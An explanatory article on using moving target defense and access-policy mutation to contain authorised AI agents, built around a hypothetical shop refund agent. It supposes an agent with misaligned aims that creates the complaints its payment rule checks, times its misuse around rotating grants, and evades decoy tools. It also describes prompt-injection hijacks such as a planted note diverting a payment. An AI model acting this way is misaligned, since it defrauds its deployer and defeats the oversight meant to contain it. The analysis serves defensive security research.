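# Moving target defense for AI agent permissions

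## Access policies, moving target defense and the authorised AI agent

Moving target defense (MTD) is a computer security approach in which a defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Most research on it changes network addresses, memory layouts or operating systems. A smaller line of work changes the access policy, the rules that decide which requests from which identities a system allows. AI agents are a new setting for this idea. Companies now give language models valid credentials to databases, payment systems and mailboxes. The deployer, the organisation that runs such an agent and sets its permissions, may still worry about how the agent will use that access.

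Little research applies moving target defense (MTD) to AI agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted 92 papers that propose or evaluate defences for agents and placed about five of them (5.4%) under MTD. No other category was smaller. Work on restricting agents to the privileges they need made up 32.6%. The survey also warns that constant shifting can make the agents unreliable.

### Identity and permission

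Authentication establishes that a requester is entitled to use the identity it presents. Authorisation is the decision to permit or deny that requester a particular access. The standard American account of both is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). In the guide, a requester can be a person or an autonomous program, so an AI agent fits the framework without special treatment.

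The simplest policy is a list of names attached to each file or service. Role-based access control instead gives permissions to jobs, such as manager or analyst, and an administrator assigns each person a role. In both schemes, someone decides who gets access before any request arrives. As a result, according to Hu and colleagues, users on the lists accumulate privileges that nobody remembers to revoke, and administrators of role-based systems have to create many narrow roles when decisions depend on several facts at once, such as location and recent training.

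Attribute-based access control (ABAC) grants or denies each request as it arrives, based on attributes of the requester, the resource and the circumstances. In the guide's example, a hospital rule lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A nurse who moves to another department loses that access as soon as the personnel record changes, even though the rule stays the same. A deployer can therefore change what a requester may do by changing either the rule or the attributes it uses.

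### A refund agent and one of its requests

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. For example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Another company, the developer, trained the model. The shop's software passes customers' messages to the model, keeps its notes between steps and turns its output into calls to three tools, which read the order database, issue payments and send email. The software attaches a token to every call as the agent's credential. The agent is authorised because the token is valid and the shop issued it on purpose.

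A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a $60 kettle. The model looks up the order and outputs a proposed payment of $60. This output is only text, so no money has moved yet. The software sends the call to a policy enforcement point, a gate in front of the payment system. The gate passes it to a policy decision point, which decides whether to permit the payment using facts from a policy information point: the agent's role, the price of the order, the card that paid for it, and whether a complaint is open. Suppose the rule lets an agent with the role "refunds" return up to the order's price to the original card while a complaint is open. Every condition holds, so the decision point permits the payment and the gate releases it. The shop's staff write and test such rules at a fourth component, the policy administration point. Policy mutation, meaning any repeated change to an access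 policy made as a defence, is introduced there.

The key feature of this arrangement is that the gate is outside the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares an agent's runtime to an operating system's kernel, which enforces its boundaries whatever the programs above it do. It argues that the runtime must likewise keep enforcing its policy even when someone has manipulated the model. This is containment, which means limiting the harm an agent can do, whatever it intends.

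In practice, access control is often cruder, relying on roles or API keys, the long strings of characters that programs present to online services. These methods authenticate an identity once and then allow everything on a fixed list. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) finds this a poor match for agents, whose actions depend on context and are hard to foresee. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict, and whether policies could update as its context changes. Official guidance has not settled these questions, and in November 2026 the NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the work as soliciting comments.

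### What moves, how it moves and when

Designers of an MTD system choose what to move, how to move it and when, according to *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, a survey by Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019). *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) still defines MTD by the same three choices.

Address randomisation is the familiar example of MTD. Some bugs let an attacker make a program jump to a chosen memory address, which is useful only if the attacker knows what is there. The defence loads the program's parts at random positions, usually chosen when the program starts, so the jump usually lands in the wrong place and the program crashes. There must be too many possible positions for the attacker to try them all. Cho and colleagues report an earlier study in which Farris and Cybenko consulted 120 cyber defence experts on 39 MTD techniques. Randomising address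 layouts or instruction sets came out best on cost and effectiveness together, and randomising networks came out worst, though the study measured effectiveness only by the extra work for the attacker.

Address randomisation lets the defender surprise the attacker without inconveniencing legitimate users, because the operating system works out the new positions as it loads the program and users never have to learn them. Permissions are harder to move in this way, because an agent that uses a permission has to find out, if only by trying, whether it has that permission.

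Some systems change policy on a timer, some when an event such as an intrusion alert occurs, and hybrids do both. Event-based systems depend on how well they detect those events. The time between changes is called the mutation interval. Cho and colleagues point out that an attacker can scan the system and break in before anything changes if the interval is too long. With too short an interval, the defender spends resources on changes when nobody is attacking and degrades the service. They favour timed changes while the defender knows little about the attacker, and event-based changes once attacks have become easier to recognise.

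### Credentials, rules and grants

"Rotating an agent's access" can mean three different things, and they do very different work. Suppose the shop makes one change an hour.

| | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential rotation | Token A: read, pay, email | Token B: read, pay, email | Token C: read, pay, email |
| Rule mutation | Pay if the role is "refunds" and a complaint is open | As at 09:00, and the call comes from the support servers | As at 09:00, and the session began in the ticketing system |
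| Grant rotation | Read, pay | Email | Pay |

Credential rotation replaces a password, key or token without changing the permissions attached to it. Its purpose is to limit the use of stolen credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, explains that an API key does not prove who is using it. Anyone who obtains the key can call the service, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs. If rotation replaces the refund agent's token A with token B at 10:00, a thief who copied token A at 09:30 can no longer use it. The agent receives token B through ordinary renewal and can continue what it was doing, whether or not that was harmful.

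Rule mutation changes the conditions a system checks before granting access, but not who is meant to have access. In *Mutated Policies*, Rubio-Medrano, Lamp and colleagues (2017) proposed adding randomly chosen conditions that legitimate users already meet, to defend against attackers who forge attributes. For example, an attacker who has faked the role "refunds" may not know that this hour's rule also checks which server the call came from. The real refund agent calls from that server, so it passes. It should pass every version of the rule, and if it fails one, the mutation is faulty.

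Only grant rotation changes what the authorised agent can do, by changing which permissions its identity holds from one interval to the next. This changes the agent's exposure, which is the set of permissions it holds at a given moment, weighted by the harm each could do. With invented weights of 3 for the database, 5 for payments and 2 for email, an agent that holds all three permissions permanently has an exposure of 10. Under the schedule in the table, its exposure is 8, then 2, then 5, an average of 5. The drawback is under-grant, which means withholding a permission that a legitimate task needs. For example, a customer who is owed money at 10:00 has to wait until 11:00.

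The halved average overstates the protection, however, because over the three hours the agent has held every permission it held before. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes the same gap in networks whose links change. In a network of four nodes, numbered 0 to 3, a defender might want to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. At even steps the live links join 0 to 1 and 2 to 3; at odd steps they join 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. Someone who inspects the network at an even step sees no link between the two pairs, but a message can go from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

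Takashita's argument is about links, not permissions, but it also applies wherever an agent can keep something from one interval to the next. The refund agent never has access to both the database and the mailbox in the same hour, but it can still copy customers' addresses into its notes at 09:00 and email them out at 10:00. Wiping the notes on the hour would prevent this, but it would also disrupt every refund in progress.

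### Mistakes, hijacking and aims of its own

An authorised agent can do harm because it makes a mistake, because someone's text has hijacked it, or because it pursues its own aims. A harmful payment may look the same in the shop's records in all three cases, but the measures that would contain the harm differ considerably.

An agent can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. In an example from NIST, an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and delete an entire dataset. The refund agent might misplace a decimal point and try to refund $6,000 for the kettle. Ordinary access policies can contain these mistakes. The cap at the order's price blocks that payment at any hour, and an agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them. MTD adds almost nothing, because there is no attacker whose knowledge could go out of date. Withholding permission to make payments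 for an hour prevents that hour's errors, but it also stops that hour's refunds, and if the complaints queue up, the errors will probably happen when the agent processes them later.

Hijacking usually works through prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in the material can pass for a genuine one. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the shop's. Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note that an attacker, Eve, has written to look like a message from Alice, with an instruction to send the $1,500 to Eve. The agent, the tool and the amount are the same in both transfers, so a fixed rule about the payment tool cannot distinguish them unless someone has listed every legitimate payee in advance.

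*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this threat on supercomputers and calls it the "hijacked authorized agent". Such an agent passes both authentication and authorisation checks, because its credentials are genuine and its permissions already cover what the attacker wants. The paper's system compares the agent's behaviour with limits derived from its task. Its responses escalate from throttling to withdrawing access, suspending the job, and finally ending the job and revoking the credentials.

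For the refund agent, containing a hijack means stopping calls that the customer's request does not justify. The rule about the original card already stops a diverted payment, but not an email full of other people's addresses. Ma and colleagues use a more general defence, in which a language model labels each proposed call, for instance by whether its recipient follows from the user's request, and fixed rules turn the labels into a decision. No malicious call went through in 7,545 attack cases built from two benchmarks, which suggests that a defence against hijacking does not need a moving policy. Rotating permissions can still help, because whoever plants a note generally cannot see which permissions the agent will hold when it reads it. A demand for payment fails if the agent reads it during the email-only hour. But a note can also tell the agent to keep trying, or to use whatever tools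 it finds.

In the third case, the agent pursues a misaligned goal without anyone having deceived it. NIST lists this separately from adversarial attack, as the risk that uncompromised models game their specifications or "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Suppose training has left the refund agent with a goal that the shop would reject and that money would further. The agent needs no reconnaissance, since it can discover its permissions by using them, and it can wait. If it can also open complaints, it can create the complaint that the payment rule checks for. Containing the agent would then require rules that check facts it cannot write, and a limit on what it can do over the whole cycle of grants, since an hourly limit would only spread the payments out.

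The results from Ma and colleagues do not cover an agent with its own aims. They assumed a benign request and an attacker who controls only what the tools return, and they used the same model to run the agent and to label its calls. An agent with its own aims would therefore be labelling its own calls for the gate. Watching the agent for part of the cycle is a weak substitute, because Takashita shows that a defender who observes less than a full cycle and blocks only the crossings seen has no protection against an adversary who then chooses when to act.

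## How access rules are mutated, and whom the mutation stops

Rule mutation began as a defence against forged attributes. In *Towards a Moving Target Defense Approach for Attribute-based Access Control*, Rubio-Medrano, Lamp and colleagues (2016) described two organisations that share resources. Organisation A lets staff from organisation B open its files if they hold an attribute that B issues, such as a job title. Anyone who breaks into B's staff directory or forges a title can then open A's files, because A's access check cannot detect a false title.

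Under the proposed defence, A would keep adding conditions that real staff already meet, such as working on a particular ward. The 2016 paper describes this idea but reports no experiments. A year later, in *Mutated Policies*, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues turned it into two algorithms and tested them on data.

### From an access log to a new rule

The defender builds an "attribute bag", a table with one row for each past request. Each row holds the system's decision and every attribute the defender could collect about the requester, the resource and the circumstances, including those the current rule ignores. A program then searches the table for attributes that nearly all permitted requesters share and refused requesters lack. For each rule, it adds a random subset of these attributes to the original conditions, and a requester must meet all of them. The decision point enforces the mutated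 rule until the program replaces it with one that uses another random subset.

A set of n suitable attributes has 2ⁿ possible subsets, including the empty one, which leaves the rule unchanged. Three attributes give 8 versions of a rule, and ten give 1,024. Rubio-Medrano and colleagues switch between the versions at random times but do not recommend a mutation interval.

The search uses association analysis, a data-mining method for finding items that occur together. An association A → B means that records containing A are likely to contain B too. Two numbers measure its strength:

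- Support is the number of records containing both A and B, divided by the number of all records.
- Confidence is the number of records containing both A and B, divided by the number containing A.

To define a good mutation, the 2017 paper compares two groups of people. Call S the people who meet the rule's original conditions and C the people who have the added attribute, and write |S| and |C| for the size of each group. Then:

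- f-usability = |S| − |C|
- f-safety = |C| − |S|

The first value is meant to capture authorised people whom the mutated rule will shut out because they lack the added attribute. The second is meant to capture unauthorised people whom the extra condition will not stop because they have it. Ideally, all authorised people have the attribute and no one else does, so both values are zero.

### Ten records from a hospital

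In the paper's running example, staff may open a patient's record if their staff ID is on a list. The attribute bag holds ten requests, each from a different person.

| Request | ID on the list | Location | Role | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Surgery | Surgeon | Refused |
| 2 | Yes | Emergency room | Nurse | Permitted |
| 3 | Yes | Emergency room | Physician | Permitted |
| 4 | Yes | Emergency room | Physician | Permitted |
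| 5 | Yes | Emergency room | Nurse | Permitted |
| 6 | Yes | Emergency room | Surgeon | Permitted |
| 7 | Yes | Emergency room | Physician | Permitted |
| 8 | Yes | Paediatrics | Physician | Permitted |
| 9 | No | Emergency room | Lab technician | Refused |
| 10 | No | Radiology | Staff | Refused |

The program starts with the original rule. Seven of the ten requests came from someone on the list and were granted, so the support is 0.7. Nobody on the list was refused, so the confidence is 7/7, or 1. The program requires a confidence of 1 because a lower value could mean that the system sometimes refuses people who meet the rule.

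It then tries adding the condition that the request comes from the emergency room. Six requests meet both conditions and received permission, which gives a support of 0.6 and again a confidence of 1. The algorithm's usability index is the share of authorised requests that the extra condition would lose:

(0.7 − 0.6) / 0.7 ≈ 0.14

The lost request is number 8. The physician who made it is on the list and is entitled to open the record, but works in paediatrics, so the mutated rule denies the request. Administrators set a threshold for the share of authorised requests they are willing to lose. In their tests on artificial hospital data, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues set it at 0.005, or one request in 200. The emergency-room condition far exceeds that threshold, although the paper uses it to illustrate a mutation. The 2016 paper has a similar table, but its extra condition requires the staff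 member and the patient to be in the same place. That condition would also lose one permitted request in seven, from a physician in the pharmacy whose patient was elsewhere in the hospital.

In request 9, the lab technician is denied access because the mutated rule still requires a listed ID and the technician is not on the list. If the technician forged a listed ID, the location check would not stop them, because they are in the emergency room. It would only stop an attacker who tried the same thing from somewhere else, such as home.

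The formal definitions don't detect either problem. Seven people are on the list and seven are in the emergency room, so f-usability and f-safety are both at their ideal value of zero, even though each group contains someone the other lacks. The usability index detects the lockout because it counts only people who meet both conditions. The safety index works less well. As printed in the paper, it is the support among refused requests minus the support among permitted ones, divided by the support among refused requests, which here gives (0.1 − 0.6) / 0.1, or −5. With the threshold at zero, as in the paper's tests, the program would reject an attribute only if more refused than permitted requesters shared it. This is much looser than the paper's stated aim of keeping the number of refused requesters who share the attribute close to zero.

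### What an attacker has to forge

Both papers assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the software that evaluates the rules, and cannot forge the added attributes before the next mutation. They defend the second assumption by pointing out that an attacker who could change any attribute at will would defeat every attribute-based policy, whether or not its rules mutated.

Even under these assumptions, it is unclear how much of the protection comes from changing the rule. Suppose a rule has three suitable extra attributes, and the program picks each of their eight subsets equally often as the set to check. An attacker who has forged a staff ID but has none of the three attributes gets in only when the program picks the empty subset, which is one interval in eight. An attacker who also has two of the three gets in whenever the subset omits the third, which is half the intervals, and if blocked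 can try again later. A fixed rule that checked all three would stop both attackers every time.

A defender could still rotate the conditions for two reasons. First, each condition shuts out a few legitimate users, so checking fewer at once shuts out fewer of them at any given moment. Second, an attacker who has studied one version of the rule and forged what it requires may find that the next version requires something else. But this works only against attackers who cannot forge what every condition requires.

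Later work by the same group suggests that rules should require more attributes. In *Proactive Risk Assessment for Preventing Attribute-Forgery Attacks to ABAC Policies* (2020), Rubio-Medrano, Claramunt and colleagues simulated forgery against policies from the research literature and from organisations such as Britain's National Health Service. Some policies failed when the attacker forged just one or two attributes. The weak policies tended to join conditions with "or". In the paper's example, an app admits anyone who is at least 21, uses an Android phone and is in the United States, or anyone with the role "Admin". An attacker has to forge three attributes to get in the first way, but only one to get in the second way. The researchers suggested using fewer "or" conditions and joining more attributes with "and". They mentioned *Mutated Policies* as one way to add attributes, but a fixed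 rule can also include more of them.

### Amazon's records and four test policies

Rubio-Medrano and colleagues first checked whether correlated attributes exist in real data, using a dataset from Amazon that covers 30,000 users, 6,454 resources and 716,063 log entries. Access to a resource correlated strongly with the user's company and location, and moderately with department and job.

The data only partly suit this purpose. Amazon (2011) described the history file as a record of people gaining or losing access, so each row is a change to someone's permissions, not an attempt to use one. Rubio-Medrano and colleagues treated the rows as permitted requests, and one of their printed examples records the removal of a permission with the decision "true". The file contains no refusals, so the safety index was zero in every run. The experiment therefore could not show whether people without access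 had the same company and location as people with it, though in a company's internal records many of them probably did.

The researchers also split the data into separate files for individual resources and found that smaller files produced more correlated attributes. They suspected that a small file does not represent everyone who may need the resource. This matters for a newly installed AI agent because its history is short. If the refund agent's first forty refunds all happen on weekdays, "the day is a weekday" correlates perfectly with permission, and a mutation that uses it will block the first legitimate refund on a Saturday.

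The second set of tests used artificial data. The researchers generated hospital records like those in the table above and took four sample policies from earlier research, for healthcare, online video, project management and a university. Each policy had between 6 and 12 rules. The researchers picked the rules that protected the most sensitive resources, treated the attributes in those rules as forged, and planted correlated attributes for the program to find. The search time grew in proportion to the number of records and did not depend on the strength of the correlation. The tests show that a program can find correlated attributes in reasonable time where they exist, but the researchers did not report how many forged requests the mutated rules rejected, so it is unclear how much harder an attack becomes.

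### Turning the method on insiders

In the same year, Takabi and Jafarian (2017), in *Insider Threat Mitigation Using Moving Target Defense and Deception*, proposed combining moving target defense with deception in attribute-based access control, this time against insiders. They called the work an "ongoing effort", and Balogun and Takabi (2022) gave a fuller design in *An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control*. They argued that insiders are hard to stop because they already know an organisation's access policies, hierarchy and schedules. If so, changing the rules should hinder insiders more than outsiders, because insiders have more knowledge to lose.

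The first of the framework's two parts is a set of decoys called honey attributes. A program estimates the sensitivity of each attribute of a protected object from the actions people can take on the object and how many people may take them. It then generates false versions of the sensitive attributes, similar in meaning to the real ones. When the decision point refuses a request, the system shows the requester these decoys and checks whether the requester uses them.

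The second part mutates the rules, much as in the 2017 paper but with a faster search. The older program used Apriori, which generates candidate combinations of attributes and rescans the data to check them. Balogun and Takabi used FP-Growth, which reads the data twice and stores the combinations in a tree. Their program keeps attributes whose support and confidence exceed set thresholds. It has no equivalent of the usability or safety index, so it does not estimate how many authorised people a new condition would shut out. The printed algorithm also creates a rule from each correlated attribute without specifying that the rule keeps the original conditions. If a new rule lacked them, anyone with the correlated attribute could get in, which would weaken the policy.

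The experiments used a sample of 40,000 Californian school records, drawn from about 1.27 million on staff and 3.2 million on course enrolments. These records describe people and courses and contain no access requests. The experiments timed two algorithms, FP-Growth and Apriori, as they searched for frequent combinations of attributes, and counted the combinations found. At the lowest support threshold, 0.025, FP-Growth took 20 seconds and Apriori 154. At the highest, 0.25, they took 3 and 125 seconds. Higher thresholds also left fewer combinations. No insider, real or simulated, tried to get past the mutated rules or came across a decoy. The paper concludes that the framework does not affect usability, but it reports no measurement of how often legitimate requests were refused and leaves a user study to future work.

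The paper also uses "insider threat" in two senses. It quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition, in which an insider uses authorised access to do harm. But its stated goal is to make it harder for insiders to gain *unauthorised* access, and its threat model is about insiders who forge attributes or alter rules. That model covers a school secretary who forges a head teacher's role to read staff files, but not a head teacher who reads the same files out of spite, although both fit the agency's definition. Balogun's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Designing Robust, Dynamic, AI-Powered Access Control for Insider Threat Mitigation*, combines the decoys with the mutation and lists forged attributes and leaked policies among the threats. Both help someone get round a rule, which the head teacher doesn't need to do because the rules already allow the access.

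### Why an authorised holder always passes

In a mutation that works perfectly, everyone who meets the original rule also has every added attribute, so f-usability is zero and the program could pick any subset without locking anyone out. Every mutated rule then permits exactly the same people as the original, whether there are 8 versions or 1,024 and whether the rule changes every day or every second. A malicious person in the authorised group passes every version, because the program chose conditions that the whole group meets.

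An imperfect mutation stops some authorised people regardless of their intent. In the hospital table, the emergency-room condition stops one of the seven people on the list. If exactly one of the seven were malicious and malice were unrelated to location, the condition would have a one-in-seven chance of stopping that person. Otherwise it would lock out an innocent physician and let the malicious colleague through. Tightening the usability threshold removes this accidental protection.

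Rubio-Medrano and colleagues wrote that their approach "is tailored to defeat attacks originated by external agents", meaning attackers from outside the organisation. They contrasted it with an earlier system by Bailey and colleagues, which aims to limit insider attacks by watching for abnormal behaviour and tightening or loosening the policy in response. Bailey later co-wrote a survey of such self-adaptive systems, *Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (Montrieux, de Lemos and Bailey, 2019), which starts from the observation that any access can be abused, however finely an organisation draws its rules. Such a system has to observe how people use their permissions, whereas rule mutation checks only whether they meet the conditions.

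The same argument applies to AI agents. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that applies attribute-based access control to agents' tool calls. A small client program acts as the gate and sends each call's context to a server, which decides whether to allow the call. Suppose the shop protected its refund agent this way and began to mutate the rules. The new rules would also check facts such as which server the call came from or whether the session began in the ticketing system. The client would report the same facts for a fair refund and a fraudulent one. A thief who used a copy of the agent's token from another machine might fail the new checks, but mutation would not stop the agent itself, whether someone had hijacked it or it had aims of its own.

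Choosing different conditions could help, but the benefit wouldn't depend on mutation. For example, a rule that permits a refund only if the payment system itself has recorded a double charge would block many fraudulent refunds, and it would work just as well if it never changed.

A colleague who wants more access than the job allows falls between the outsider and the authorised holder. Whether the mutation stops this colleague depends on which correlated attributes the program finds, and colleagues often share those attributes. In the Amazon data, they were company and location. The lab technician with a forged ID passes the location check because she shares that location with authorised colleagues. If the refund agent tried to reach the payroll system with a forged role, a condition about the company's network would not stop it, since it already runs there, but a condition about the finance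 department's own servers might.

### Outdated knowledge and decoys

Mutation could expose an insider even where it does not keep them out. Suppose a clerk at the shop knows the nine o'clock version of the refund rule and forges the role it requires. At ten o'clock the rule also starts to check that calls come from the support servers, so the clerk's call from a laptop fails. The real refund agent would have called from those servers. If the mutated rule closely fits the authorised group, few legitimate requests fail, and a refusal is good evidence that something is wrong. A poor fit will also trigger alarms for people like the physician in paediatrics.

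This is the best case for using rule mutation against insiders, but it does not cover an agent that stays within its permissions. The refund agent only proposes a payment, and the software around it supplies the attributes, so the agent does not rely on knowledge of the rule that could go out of date. A refusal can reveal an attempt to get something the requester was never meant to have.

Decoys may reveal more, depending on where the defender puts them. Balogun and Takabi's honey attributes appear only after a refusal, so an agent that makes only permitted requests never sees one. A decoy permission sits among an identity's real permissions, so an authorised agent can find it without first being refused. Balogun and Takabi credit Kaghazgaran and Takabi with adding such honey permissions to role-based access control in 2015.

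*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar device for language-model agents. The deployer adds false tools to the model's tool list, with default names such as "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". No legitimate task uses them, so any call sets off an alarm. If the refund agent calls "system_key_dump", the shop learns that the agent tried to act outside its job, but not whether the cause was a mistake, a hijacking or an aim of the agent's own. A fraudulent refund sets off no alarm, because the agent sends it with the real payment tool.

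Decoys work best against intruders who do not know their way around. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) studies false documents placed among a user's files to catch masqueraders, people who have taken over someone else's identity. A masquerader has to search for anything valuable and may open a decoy in the process, while the owner mostly knows where things are. A refund agent that goes straight to the order it is handling is in the owner's position, so decoys would probably not catch it even if it misused the refund.

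Attacking agents can also recognise decoy systems and avoid them, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes, and a tool called "admin_shell" in a refund agent's list is an obvious decoy. It might help to replace the shop's false tools every day, so that an agent that had worked out which ones were false would have to start again. This would not delay any refunds, because refunds don't use the false tools. In this respect, a moving decoy is more like a randomised memory address than a rotating permission. Moving decoys would still catch only an agent that tried something outside its job.

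It is hard to say how much decoys add in practice. According to *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of language-model agents faced with decoy credentials, few researchers have compared a system with decoys to an equally well-secured system without them. The study links each decoy alarm to an action against the client that set it off, and also measures what happens to a legitimate client on the same system.

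## What moving target theory predicts for an attacker who already has access

According to *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), each reconfiguration in a moving target defense "effectively resets the attacker's information". The benefit therefore depends on how much the attacker has to find out. Even an intruder with valid credentials usually has a lot to learn. In one scenario from *MTD-Playground* (2026), a framework for testing network defences, an attacker gets into a public web server with phished or leaked credentials, but must still reach the internal machines and gain higher privileges before getting to the database. The refund agent doesn't need to take these steps because it starts with access to the database.

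### A service, a secret key and the inputs that must still work

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, worked out how much a defender gains by moving. Their model has a service S, such as a web server, with a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender picks a secret key k at random and runs a transformed version of the service, Sₖ. The transformation has to meet two conditions:

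- For every legitimate input x, Sₖ(x) ≈ S(x). The sign ≈ means that the two versions behave alike in the ways that matter to users.
- For every attack a of the kind the defence targets, S(a) compromises the service but Sₖ(a) does no harm.

Instruction set randomisation, for example, scrambles a program's instructions with the key k when the program loads and unscrambles each one just before it runs, so the program works as usual. Code that an attacker has injected was never scrambled, so unscrambling turns it into nonsense and the program probably crashes. Evans and colleagues count a crash as a success for the defender because it exposes no data. An attacker who learns k can scramble the malicious code correctly and get it to run.

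A moving defence draws a new key, k, from time to time. An attack built for the old key fails if the key changes before the attack is complete.

### What a changing key does to each kind of attack

| Attack | How it works | Predicted benefit of changing the key |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Exploits something the key does not alter | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply the key to the attacker's input | None |
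| Brute force | Tries one key after another | At most doubles the expected time |
| Entropy reduction | Uses an attack that works for many keys at once | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Sends a request that reveals the key, then attacks | Large only if the key changes between the two |
| Incremental | Learns the key piece by piece over many probes | Possibly large |

A moving target defense can be simple to circumvent. For example, randomising a web server's memory and instructions does not stop an attacker who types database commands into a badly written search form, because the flaw is in the application's logic.

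Deputy attacks take their name from the "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) recounts the original case, in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let its caller choose the output file's name. A caller who named the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it. Similarly, an attacker who can get a program to scramble malicious code does not need to know the key. Changing the key does not stop the attack, because the program always has the current one.

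The factor of two for brute force follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are N equally likely keys and only one works. Against a fixed key, the attacker can cross off every failed guess. The right key is equally likely to come first, second or last in the attacker's list, so the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

If the defender redraws the key after every try, a failed guess rules nothing out, and each try succeeds with probability 1/N. Call the average number of tries E. The attacker always makes one try and, with probability 1 − 1/N, is then back at the start, so

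E = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × E, which gives E = N.

With eight keys, the attacker needs 4.5 tries on average against a fixed key and 8 against a moving one. With N keys, moving the key multiplies the average number of tries by 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than 2. Redrawing the key more than once between tries doesn't increase it further. Evans and colleagues cite an attack that searched 65,536 possible memory positions on a web server and succeeded in 216 seconds on average. Doubling that time gives the defender about three and a half more minutes.

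Entropy reduction lowers N. For example, an attacker can put 127 bytes of do-nothing instructions in front of malicious code, so a jump to any of 128 positions reaches it. The factor of two then applies to a much shorter search.

A probing attack leaves the defender very little time because software can build the exploit from what the probe reveals. The gap between probe and attack may be only two network round trips.

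Incremental attacks are where movement helps most. Take a four-byte key, and suppose the attacker can confirm each byte before starting on the next. There are 256⁴ keys, about 4.3 billion, but the attacker needs only 514 probes on average and never more than 1,024. Now suppose that the defender redraws the key after every m probes, so the attacker has to find all four bytes within m probes or start again. For m up to 256, the formula in Evans and colleagues' model reduces to

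P(m) = C(m, 4) / 256⁴,

where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from m. If m is 100, one round succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts. The 1,024 probes that were certain to break a fixed key now succeed less than 1% of the time. But an automated attacker can keep going, and after about 250,000 probes the chance of success reaches 90%. Evans and colleagues therefore call a change every 50 or 100 probes ineffective. With a change every four probes, the fastest rate that makes any difference, the attacker would need about 40 billion.

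Better secrecy would not stop circumvention or deputy attacks. Evans and colleagues also discuss a defence with no secret, which feeds the same input to several copies of a program, each transformed differently, and raises an alarm if their behaviour diverges. Guessing and probing fail against this defence, but the other two attacks can still work.

### Why misuse of a needed permission gets through

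When we apply the model to permissions, the service is the set of tools behind the gate, the key is the current version of the access policy, and the legitimate inputs are the requests that the agent's task requires.

A hijacked agent is then a deputy for whoever planted the malicious note. That attacker does not need to know the current token or rule, because the shop's software attaches the token and supplies the attributes. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the threat this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." An agent with its own aims is closer to circumvention, because it can misuse a permission it already holds without knowing anything the defender has hidden.

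This gives a short argument:

1. A policy mutation must let through every request that the task needs.
2. Some harmful requests use only permissions that the task needs, and match an honest request in everything the gate can check.
3. The gate decides from what it can check, so it treats matching requests alike.
4. The mutated policy therefore lets those harmful requests through, however often it changes.

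The first premise is Evans and colleagues' condition on legitimate inputs. A deployer can choose to give it up, and does so by rotating grants. A crash that stops injected code may be acceptable for a web server, but under-grant stops the work that the agent is there to do. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013) want every component of a system to keep changing, but even they accept, in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, that a public web server needs some fixed part so that legitimate users can reach it. If the shop drops the premise, it delays honest and dishonest refunds alike, and people seeking dishonest refunds can usually wait.

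The second premise is weaker than it looks, because better checks can distinguish many requests that seem identical. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) have a language model plan the task from the user's request alone, before any outside text can influence it. The plan lists the tools the task needs and where each value should come from, and a checker compares the agent's calls with it. In one case, a user asked an agent to star, or bookmark, her own code repository, and an injected instruction told it to star the attacker's. The tool was right, but the repository's name did not match the request, so the checker blocked the call. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 1%. These checks help because they use more facts, as the rule requiring a recorded double charge does, and they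 help with or without mutation.

Some harmful requests still match. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a project and says that her address is in a certain file. An attacker has altered the file, so the agent invites the attacker instead. The agent calls the same tools in the same order as in an honest run and takes each value from the same source, so a check that uses only those features can't distinguish the two runs. Wang and colleagues left such cases out of their evaluation because the user had chosen to trust the file, which is a reasonable way to assign blame but doesn't prevent the attack.

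*AIRGuard* (2026) similarly notes that an email address can be valid, and appear in a document the agent was asked to read, yet belong to someone who should not receive the message. The message should be sent only if the task justifies it, and the gate may have no record that settles this. For example, if a customer says that the kettle never arrived and the shop has no delivery record, the gate cannot distinguish an honest $60 refund from a fraudulent one.

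Researchers who work on access control for agents accept this limit. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to find time for a meeting and deletes other events to make room. The system prevents the deletions if the user has not granted permission to change those events. If the job includes rescheduling, the agent needs that permission, and the system cannot determine whether the agent has deleted the right event.

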